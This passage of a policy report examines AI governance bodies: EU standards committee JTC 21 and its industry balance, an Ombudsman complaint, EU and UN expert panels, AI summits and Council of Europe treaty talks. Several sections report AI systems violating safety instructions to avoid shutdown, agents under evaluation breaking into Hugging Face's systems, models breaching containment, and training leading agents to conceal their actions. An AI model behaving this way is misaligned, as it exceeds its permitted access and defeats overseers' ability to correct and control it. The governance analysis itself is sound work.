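The researchers could not confirm every person's membership, and the Commission told them that more than 200 experts were involved. If the total was 200 and all 143 people they identified were members, the combined share of companies and consultancies could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, and that of civil society from 6.5% to 35%, depending on who the other 57 were. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to assume a bias in who lists the committee online. That seems too confident, because a consultant looking for clients has more reason to advertise a committee seat than a civil servant does.

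The Commission answered by citing a survey that JTC 21's own inclusiveness group began in March 2025. According to the survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Yet in January the Commission had acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority. The two counts may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. In the campaign group's data, companies other than consultancies make up only 38%, so counting consultants as independents would put industry in the minority there too. The survey results are hard for outsiders to check because they are on a platform that requires a login.

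A headcount also doesn't show that a company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies and repeat the same argument in each. One anonymous expert described a meeting where people from seven countries agreed with each other and turned out to have the same line manager. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025), Microsoft employees regularly led the German, British and Irish delegations. The head of a delegation has to present the position its national body agreed, but companies are strong in those bodies too. The same group put the corporate share of the French, British and Dutch mirror committees at 56%, 50% and 58%. Only two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society.

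Civil society has some influence in JTC 21 despite its small numbers. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the inclusiveness group, and the consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group. An official from one national committee said that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the text, so one persistent expert can make a difference. But sustained participation takes money. The EU gives ANEC about €1.37 million a year and the trade union body €366,000, which must cover all their standards work, not just AI. One non-profit participant needed nine months to get access to the documents.

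### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about the European Commission on 16 July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. These demands followed the rules for the expert groups that advise the Commission on policy.

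The complaint relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must subject the drafting of harmonised standards to "detailed monitoring". In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it ruled that such standards form part of EU law and that there is an overriding public interest in access to them. The group argued that if standards are law, the public should be able to see who writes them.

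Anjinho opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025. The Commission had told the complainant that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it. Anjinho found this difficult to reconcile with the Court's rulings.

In its reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and reviewing the result, but it resisted wider disclosure. It argued that the Court's ruling on access does not cover drafts and minutes because they have no legal effect, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It said it could not disclose the experts' employers because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each person. It also rejected the rules for expert groups, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would exclude the companies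 that build AI systems.

The last argument is a good reason not to ban people with conflicts of interest, but it does not justify keeping those conflicts secret. An engineer could name her employer in a public register and keep her seat. The Commission also probably cannot judge whether interests are balanced without knowing whom the experts work for. The standards bodies have to report to it every six months on how they involve different groups, but these reports are a poor substitute for a list of the experts' employers.

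Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, was not fully satisfied either. In her letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitored the work and tried to include different groups. But she considered transparency unresolved because the Court had not said whether the public interest in finished standards extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting between her staff and the Commission's.

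According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she decided the case on 25 November 2026 and announced the outcome two days later. She found no maladministration because the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, subjected standards to a meaningful review before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how to do so. That request is the headline of the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

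The Ombudsman's decision clears only the Commission. She has no authority over private standards bodies, so her finding does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new law to replace the one that governs European standards. Legislators could go further than the Ombudsman by including in it a duty to disclose experts' affiliations.

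### World trade and the international committee

The strongest argument for leaving the details to standards committees is their expertise. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) write in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* that practitioners help produce specifications that are technically correct, up to date and easier for companies to apply. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation objects to letting private organisations make decisions about rights, but even she sees some advantage in keeping technical details out of legislation. Consensus also helps, because a test that competing companies have all accepted is less likely to suit only one of them, although it offers less protection when the competitors share an interest in a weak test.

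Standards also make trade easier. If Europe, Japan and Canada accept the same test, a company needs to run it only once. CEN and CENELEC therefore give priority to international standards that meet European needs. In December 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's were direct adoptions of international ones.

For AI, those international standards come from SC 42, a joint subcommittee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which has worked on them since 2018. Its members are national standards bodies. Its standards create a presumption of compliance in the EU only if the European bodies adopt them and the Commission approves the result. The four EU-funded interest groups have no automatic right to attend its meetings. In January 2025, a vice-president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42, and employees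 of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led some of its working groups. Recent data on its overall membership is scarce, but a 2004 study of ISO standards in general found that non-governmental organisations made up 3% of participants.

The two committees' approaches clashed over ISO/IEC 42001, an SC 42 standard for managing an organisation's AI work. According to an expert who sat on both committees, large American technology companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. But ISO defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and rights. Under the ISO definition, the expert said, a company could have weighed human rights against profit. JTC 21 agreed to go through the text line by line, keeping what fitted and changing the rest, and the Commission judged the international standard unsuitable.

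This outcome is good evidence that large technology companies do not simply write their own rules. They outnumbered the other participants and had a finished text, but they still did not get what they wanted. The Commission's power to refuse a standard probably helped, since companies that want legal certainty have little use for a text it would reject. But the dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some participants suspected companies of deliberately stalling but offered no proof.

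### The standards in late 2026

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Prickett's *First standard for EU AI Act targets quality management regime* reports that the two bodies announced measures to speed up the work on 30 October 2025.

The first standard to emerge was EN 18286, which covers quality management, the subject of the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. It describes how providers in any sector should set up and maintain a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC's experts had worked on the standard from the beginning. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its reference on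 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

As of October 2026, JTC 21 was still working on the other standards, including those on risk management and bias. The hardest value judgements, such as how many errors are acceptable and for whom, were therefore still unsettled. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models and pointed providers to the code of practice in the meantime.

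*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The rules for uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies that want to comply time to prepare, but people harmed by faulty systems in the meantime will not have the protections those rules would provide. Companies that dislike the rules also benefit from each month of disagreement in the committee, whether or not they caused the delay.

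The Commission could reduce that incentive by writing its own rules, called common specifications, which the Act allows when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it said it had no plans to do so but would reconsider if the finished standards failed its review. It also said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

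## Advisory forums and scientific panels

A government that wants standing advice on AI safety can set up a forum or a scientific panel. A forum brings together companies, rights groups, universities and other interests, and the organiser tries to keep them in balance. Members of a panel serve as individuals, chosen for their expertise, and are expected to judge independently of whoever employs or funds them.

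Behaviour that is proper on an advisory forum can be improper on a scientific panel. A software company's delegate to a forum who argues for lighter paperwork is doing her job, and the safeguard is that a consumer group's delegate can answer her. If she made the same argument as a panel member, she would have a conflict of interest.

The EU has both an advisory forum and a scientific panel for its AI Act, and the Commission appointed them on 1 June 2026. The Commission described the forum's contribution as "independent technical expertise" in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). That phrase fits the panel better, since many of the forum's members are there to represent an interest.

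### The EU's Advisory Forum

Article 67 of the AI Act creates the Advisory Forum to advise the Commission and the AI Board. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026), it may prepare opinions and recommendations at the request of the Commission or the Board. It can set up sub-groups, and it must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report. Members serve two-year terms, renewable once.

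The Commission must consult the forum when it prepares a request for harmonised standards or drafts common specifications. This requirement came too late for the request on high-risk systems, but it could matter for standards on general-purpose models.

Five organisations have permanent seats: the EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity, and the standards bodies CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The standards bodies will therefore help advise the Commission on the instructions it gives them. They know how long a standard takes to write, but also have their own reasons to prefer some instructions to others.

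The Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applicants. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a member on the forum, counted 36 members from registered non-profits, or about 21% (*Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum*, 2026). ECNL considers this too few for the balance that the Act requires.

Whether 36 of 174 seats is too few under the Act depends on who holds the other 138. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act requires a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests, and between small and larger companies. Universities normally count as non-commercial, but ECNL gives no figure for academics. If balance means equal numbers, the non-commercial side needs 87 seats, so academics and public bodies would have to hold 51 of the 138. If they held only 20, commercial members would have 118 seats, or 68% of the total,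 which would be hard to call balanced.

The figure of 36 therefore does not prove a breach, but it better supports the complaint that few members speak for the people AI systems affect. A professor of computer science may help the Commission meet the legal test without knowing how welfare claimants experience automated checks. Even the figure of 36 may overstate the number of public-interest groups, because trade associations are often legally non-profits.

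Even so, civil society's share of the forum is more than twice its known share of the standards committee JTC 21. Unlike the committee's experts, the forum's members are also listed in the Register of Commission Expert Groups, according to the European Commission.

### Nine months without a forum

The Commission finished choosing members nine months after applications closed. According to ECNL, the forum therefore missed the work on guidelines for prohibited practices and high-risk systems in the first half of 2026. It also missed the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems. In April 2026, ECNL brought together more than 35 civil society organisations and researchers to press the AI Office to set the forum up.

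It is unclear whether the forum would have changed any of these decisions, since its advice is not binding and its member companies and rights groups would probably have disagreed about the postponement. But ECNL describes the forum as the only formal body under the Act with a mandated role for civil society. Without it, rights groups had to rely on open consultations and meetings granted at officials' discretion, and large companies usually have more staff for both.

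The forum first met on 19 June 2026. It elected its leaders and adopted its rules of procedure only at its second meeting, on 16 November, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. The commercial and non-commercial sides each have one co-chair, however many seats they hold. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, represents the non-commercial side, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese analytics company, represents the commercial side.

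At the same meeting, the AI Office suggested topics it might want advice on, and members met in small groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents. So more than three months after the AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, the forum was still discussing what to advise on.

### Experts with ties to developers

Scientific panels can struggle to find members who are both informed and independent, because many of the people who know frontier models best work for the companies that build them or receive funding from those companies. For example, a panel might have to judge whether developers can reliably contain their models during testing. An engineer who built such a containment system knows where it is weak, but her employer could lose a profitable launch if she told governments. An academic with no ties to the company can speak freely but may never have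 seen the system.

The EU's Scientific Panel, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the *International AI Safety Report* handle this problem differently.

| Body | Who chose the people | Role of company staff | Who controls the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Scientific Panel | The Commission appointed 60 experts | None, going by the Commission's description of where members work | The panel advises; the AI Office decides what to do |
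| UN panel | The Secretary-General proposed 40 experts and the General Assembly appointed them | At least six are members | The panel |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The UK government chose the chair; states and international organisations nominated advisers | They comment on drafts | The independent writing team |

The EU comes closest to keeping company staff off its scientific panel. According to the European Commission, most of the panel's 60 experts work in academia, and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel. Thirteen members have non-EU nationalities, including American and Chinese. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms and sign a confidentiality declaration.

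The Commission publishes the members' biographies and declarations of interest. Academics can have conflicts of interest too, for instance if a developer funds a professor's laboratory. Publication lets journalists and rival researchers notice such a conflict, though it does not remove it.

A panel without company staff loses some practical knowledge, but less than it might seem, because employees have usually signed confidentiality agreements and can offer their judgement but not their employers' secrets. The AI Office can require a provider to answer questions, and the panel can help it decide what to ask. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, members supplied questions for formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. The companies had to report every time a model had breached containment and explain what they had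 changed as a result. This information is probably more useful to the EU than having one engineer from each company on the panel.

### Company employees on the UN panel

The UN has no comparable power over companies, so it has a stronger reason to want insiders. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, sets out how to choose members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that may affect their impartiality, and those the Assembly appoints must keep their disclosures up to date. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The resolution excludes UN employees but not company employees.

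More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 seats on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, according to its *FAQ*. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

Oweke, in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, reports that four panel members have their main job at a big American technology company. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls that governments widely agreed that the panel should be independent of such companies. CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* names Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* also lists Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Andrei Neznamov of the Russian bank Sberbank and Román Orús, a co-founder of Multiverse Computing.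 Including Oweke's four, at least six members, or 15% of the panel, are company employees or founders.

The limit of two does little to reduce the industry's share because it applies to each employer separately. Twenty companies could fill all 40 seats with two people each, if those people's nationalities were varied enough. The nationality limit also does little to restrict American companies. Barral is French, Tadesse is Ethiopian and Nickel is German, so none of them counts toward the American limit.

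The nationality limit prevents the two leading AI powers from dominating the membership. Two Americans and two Chinese nationals sit on the panel, together making up a tenth of its members. According to the panel's first report, the United States and China have 90% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers. The limit gives other countries a much larger voice on the panel than they have in building AI, which was part of its purpose. It also excludes some of the people with the most direct experience, although nationals of other countries may well have gained such experience in California.

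The strongest criticism concerns disclosure. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, point out that the report contains no declarations of individual members' interests. It names four donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but omits how much each gave and on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues stress that these omissions are not evidence of capture. Dignum is not an opponent of the panel, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

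Other scientific bodies differ in how openly they disclose their experts' interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency has a searchable database of its experts' declarations, while the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish its members' declarations and to set up a committee with rules on when members must step aside.

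The UN could easily publish this information, because candidates already had to provide it. A committee would matter more in practice. If the panel were assessing how Meta tests its models, it would help readers to know that Nickel works there, but it would help them more to know that he had not drafted the passage.

The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* warned that the UN office coordinating the panel's secretariat relied heavily on voluntary funding, and called for clear rules on vetting donors. Tucker and colleagues propose pooling contributions so that no donor's money is tied to a particular output.

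### How much say governments have over the text

States, as well as companies, can threaten a panel's independence. States created the UN panel and appointed its members, and they have strong views on what a report about AI should contain.

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which makes it hard for them to disown the findings afterwards. But this process also lets them weaken awkward findings, and it takes time. Oweke puts an IPCC assessment cycle at six to seven years, so one ending in 2026 would have begun before ChatGPT was released.

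The findings of the UN's AI panel are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to its FAQ, and its first report states that the members had full discretion over the content. Each member has also promised not to take instructions from any government. These assurances address most of the concern that Tucker and colleagues raised about states filtering the text. States still have indirect influence, because the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference when it reviews its digital policy at its eighty-second session, in 2027.

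Oweke reports that in the negotiations, developing countries wanted a limited channel for governments to give the panel administrative guidance and a larger role in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The compromise was a vague resolution that left out most of the working methods. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs had to write the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and disagreement themselves, whereas at the IPCC a plenary of member states decides such rules.

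In February 2026, 117 countries voted for the panel's list of 40 members, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* quotes the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, who objected to the panel's existence rather than its membership, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence".

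Ukraine had a narrower objection, to the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The nominee, Neznamov, chairs Russia's National AI Ethics Commission and works at Sberbank. A promise not to take instructions is hard to verify when a member's career depends on the state, or when the member comes from a country where refusing the government is dangerous.

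The *International AI Safety Report* involves governments without giving them control. After the Bletchley summit, the UK government commissioned Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio to chair it. The UK government's July 2025 list of the report's advisers includes both officials and academics, among them Canada's Chief Science Advisor and a professor at the University of São Paulo. The advisers also promote the findings in their own countries. Their involvement gives governments a reason to pay attention to the report, but commits them less than approving each line would.

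### The UN panel's first report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. It prepared the report in one three-day in-person meeting and more than 60 online meetings. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the central warning is that current safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities.

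The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warns in its full report that governments that wait for evidence may act too late. The panel found no reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and it cites laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

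The panel also acknowledged questions it could not answer. For example, AI is lowering the expertise people need to make biological weapons, but the panel could not say how large the resulting risk is. It had counted dozens of governance instruments and found little evidence about whether they work in practice. This lack of evidence affects every process that aims to influence such instruments, because a civil society group can secure a clause without anyone knowing whether the clause prevents harm.

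The report is less open about disagreements between members. It represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel was supposed to document disagreement as well as agreement, and that it has not explained what counts as consensus. The choice of rule could change what the report includes. For example, if the four employees of American technology companies opposed a sentence on corporate secrecy, they would lose by 36 to 4 under majority voting, but they could remove the sentence if the panel printed only what nobody strongly opposed.

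Tucker and colleagues also ask why the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of the everyday harms of existing systems, an emphasis that matches the research interests of some prominent panel members. They seem to overstate the imbalance, since the report also covers sexual deepfakes, mental health, lost jobs and languages that AI serves badly. But the panel did not explain how it chose and ranked its topics, so readers can't tell whether a different set of 40 experts would have ranked them the same way.

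Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the report's definition of AI, which describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who design and train them. He fears that governments will copy the wording and overlook who is accountable. He acknowledges that the report attributes much of the harm to design and deployment decisions. The definition is therefore at odds with the panel's own findings, and it is more likely than those findings to end up in a law.

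Another weakness is that the report relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, as Tucker and colleagues note, even though it warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own models. Choosing better members would not fix this, because the General Assembly asked the panel to synthesise existing research, not to produce its own. If only a model's developers have tested it, even 40 completely independent experts would have to use the developers' results or leave the subject out.

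### Responses to the loss-of-control incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). According to the panel, the incident combined a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel concluded that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

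The panel said it was not predicting a severe loss of control, but also that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". That is a sweeping conclusion to draw from one breach, even alongside the wider research that the brief reviews. Governments got an assessment within months instead of years, but the panel released the text unedited, and Oweke notes that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports.

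The EU panel held a special meeting on such incidents on 9 October, less than three weeks after the UN brief. The AI Office then included the panel's questions in its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel's most distinctive power is issuing a formal alert about a systemic risk, but the Commission's account of the panel's November meeting mentions no such alert. An alert would have added little because the incidents were already in the news. It would be more valuable for a danger the AI Office had not noticed.

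The panel cannot decide what happens after the companies reply. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three research and advocacy groups asked EU leaders to be ready to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal of models from the market. The groups also want the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies tell it.

### The same experts on several panels

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel with the journalist Maria Ressa, and sits on the EU panel. The UN report also cites the *International AI Safety Report*, including on how AI capabilities are progressing. If all three issue similar warnings, governments should therefore not treat them as independent findings.

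The overlap is understandable, since few scientists combine Bengio's standing with independence from the big developers. It helps the panels avoid repeating each other's work, but it also strengthens the case for explaining how each panel chooses its priorities. Bengio is also co-president of LawZero, an organisation that works on safe AI, so he has a professional interest in the subject as well as expertise.

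## International summits, treaty talks and the UN dialogue

Governments have tried three kinds of international meeting on AI safety. At a summit, a host government brings together leaders, ministers and invited guests for a few days, and governments usually issue a joint declaration. In treaty talks, states negotiate a text that will bind those that ratify it. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual forum of up to two days for all member states and outside organisations.

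| | AI summits | Council of Europe treaty talks | UN Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can attend | Whomever the host admits | States that may join the treaty; approved observers in the full committee only | All UN member states and "relevant stakeholders" |
| Who speaks | Governments, companies, researchers, civil society | Everyone in the full committee; only states and the EU in the drafting group | Governments and stakeholders, mostly in separate plenary segments |
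| Who writes the outcome | Governments | The drafting group | Two ambassadors write the summary; governments negotiate the "common understandings" due in 2027 |
| Is it binding? | No | Yes, for those that ratify, once in force | No |

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The British government limited the size of the first summit, held in November 2023. Matt Clifford, who helped plan it, expected about 100 people because Bletchley Park is a small venue and the organisers wanted a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The UK government's official guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), names 27 governments besides the host, 40 industry bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations and seven multilateral ones. Companies, universities and civil society groups outnumbered governments by about three to one, but at least 17 of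 the 46 academic and civil society organisations were universities or parts of universities, and the list included no trade unions.

Some of these guests had prominent roles. The head of the delegation from Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition with 105 member organisations, chaired a roundtable on what national policymakers should do, according to Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*. But governments published the Bletchley Declaration on the first of the two days, so most of what the guests said came too late to affect it. Ministers told the UK Parliament that 28 governments had signed, which matches the number invited plus the host. The signatories included the United States and China.

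South Korea and the UK hosted the second summit in May 2024. China Daily reported that leaders met online on the first day and ministers met in person on the second. Only ten countries and the EU adopted the leaders' text, and China was not among them. That text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), calls safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", so safety was now one of three aims. The leaders also promised to "actively include a wide range of international stakeholders in conversations around AI governance", which gives stakeholders a chance to speak but no part in drafting or deciding.

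More than two dozen governments signed a separate ministerial statement in Seoul, committing to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*. Sixteen companies made their own safety promises. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had been invited to Bletchley, told the magazine that the second summit had not necessarily fixed the first summit's lack of trade unions and civil society.

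France invited far more people to its AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025. Participants came from over 100 countries and included civil society, according to the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). India, China, more than 50 other countries and the European Commission signed the statement. Krishnamurthy (2025) reported in *AI Action Summit* that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI risks.

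The United States refused to sign the third declaration, as did the UK, which had started the summit series fifteen months earlier. US Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" would deter innovation, DW (2025) reported. The British government cited national security and "global governance", according to Full Fact's *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025).

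India opened the AI Impact Summit of February 2026 to 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) called it "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference". About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The Indian government delayed the summit's declaration by a day to collect more signatures. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that 91 countries and international organisations eventually endorsed it.

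| Summit | Who came | Who signed the main text | Place of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 120 invited governments and organisations | 28 countries and the EU | The subject of the summit |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders online, ministers in person | Ten countries and the EU for the leaders; over two dozen governments for the ministers | One of three goals |
| Paris, February 2025 | People from over 100 countries | Over 50 countries and the European Commission, without the US and UK | One of several desired qualities of AI |
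| New Delhi, February 2026 | 300,000 people, with about 118 countries taking part | 91 countries and international organisations, including the US and China | A condition for enjoying AI's benefits |

Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* reported that the United States signed the declaration in New Delhi, although the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, had said there, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Brookings thought the signature might reveal some openness to voluntary cooperation. A simpler explanation is that the declaration contained no concrete commitments, as Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, dismissed the declaration as another round of generic voluntary promises.

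Safety became less prominent on the agenda partly because more countries could influence it. According to TIME (2026), the summit series began as a place for governments to coordinate against threats from advanced AI. Brookings reports that many of the newcomers wanted to benefit from AI and feared that economic barriers, regulation or unsuitable systems would shut them out. The shift towards their concerns is a sign that their presence had some effect, even if people who worry most about frontier models dislike the result.

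The change was only partial. Yoshua Bengio presented the *International AI Safety Report* in New Delhi, and IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reported so much talk of cooperation and shared tools that it "almost seemed like a shift back" to the discussions at Bletchley.

More people attended the summits' panels and exhibitions, but no more took part in the drafting, which officials did elsewhere. Before the New Delhi meeting, EU officials sent member states' delegations a revised text, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The text left the number of signatory countries blank and carried a notice restricting it to "a specific community of recipients".

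### Behind closed doors in Strasbourg

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states separate from the EU, produced the first international treaty on AI meant to bind the states that join it. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so its scope is wider than AI safety as governments discussed it at Bletchley.

Civil society had good access at first. From 2019 to 2021, a preparatory committee studied whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. Civil society observers took part in all its meetings and worked with national delegations on suggestions, according to Verfassungsblog (2023). In 2022, a new committee took over to negotiate the treaty. That September, it set up a drafting group open only to potential parties to the treaty (states and the EU).

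Six observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, wrote to the chair to object. They asked for seats in the drafting group or, failing that, permission to attend without speaking. When the full committee discussed the requests in January 2023, four member states supported closer observation, according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023). The committee refused both requests.

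The chair, Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, gave procedural reasons. He said that the committee had already made its decision and that involving stakeholders in a treaty negotiation did not mean opening every step to them. The minutes also cite "long-established practices of intergovernmental cooperation".

Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* quoted another reason from the news site Euractiv, which reported that the United States had asked for a closed group so that countries' positions would not become public. Euractiv's anonymous sources said that the committee had never formally agreed to this, and that the secretariat, under American pressure, recorded the proposal as a decision because it wanted the US to sign the treaty. Even if that account of September is right, the committee deliberately upheld the arrangement in January.

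The reported reason would explain why the committee rejected even silent observers. Such observers could not have slowed the talks, but they would have heard what each government wanted. Confidentiality has some value in a negotiation, because delegates can give up a position more easily if nobody outside knows they held it. It also lets a government oppose a safeguard without defending that choice at home.

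One such choice was whether the treaty should cover companies. The first draft applied only to AI systems that public bodies operate. Several delegations wanted to include the private sector, but Britain's early comments did not ask for this. Statewatch thought this put Britain close to the American position. The public could compare the positions only because Statewatch had published the delegations' comments.

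Observers could still influence the text. The full committee, which they could attend, met before and after every drafting session, and they could propose wording before each session. Within a few days of the session, they received the new draft with reasons for the changes, and they could comment again up to and during the next full meeting. Most consultations offer less, since respondents rarely see reasons while a text is still open. But observers could not answer an objection when a delegate raised it, and by the time they saw the draft, the states might already have made a deal that nobody wanted to reopen.

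In January 2023, AlgorithmWatch and six partner organisations issued a joint statement on the Council of Europe's AI treaty (AlgorithmWatch, *Civil society observers call for an effective Council of Europe Convention*). They urged the negotiators to treat the preparatory committee's work as the baseline for the treaty (Access Now, *Civil Society Statement on the Council of Europe Convention on AI*, 2023). In July, observers wrote to the chair again to say they deeply regretted their exclusion (ECNL, *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards*, 2023).

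The final treaty requires its parties to address risks from companies, but leaves them some choice about how. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records declarations by Norway and the EU that they will apply the treaty's principles and obligations to private actors, which the EU will do through the AI Act. Ukraine declared that it would instead take "other appropriate measures". Nobody can tell whether observers in the drafting group would have secured a stricter rule, since a government that opposed one could still have refused to sign.

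The closed talks did produce an American signature on 5 September 2024, the day the treaty opened for signature. Albania became the 21st signatory in June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). But a signatory is not bound until it ratifies, and by October 2026 only the EU had ratified. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the remaining four must come from countries that are. The treaty would then take effect just over three months later at the earliest. If the fifth ratification came on 15 January 2027, for example, it would take effect on 1 May.

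### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN's Global Dialogue began with far more open rules. The General Assembly created it by consensus in August 2025 in resolution 79/325, which also established the UN's scientific panel on AI. Paragraphs 4 to 8 of the resolution set out the Dialogue's design.

Paragraph 4 describes a platform "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders" for discussing cooperation, sharing lessons and holding open discussions. The paragraph gives the platform no power to make rules. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is the first of seven listed topics, followed by gaps in countries' capacity. The platform does not cover military uses, although these are among the uses that governments would find hardest to restrain alone.

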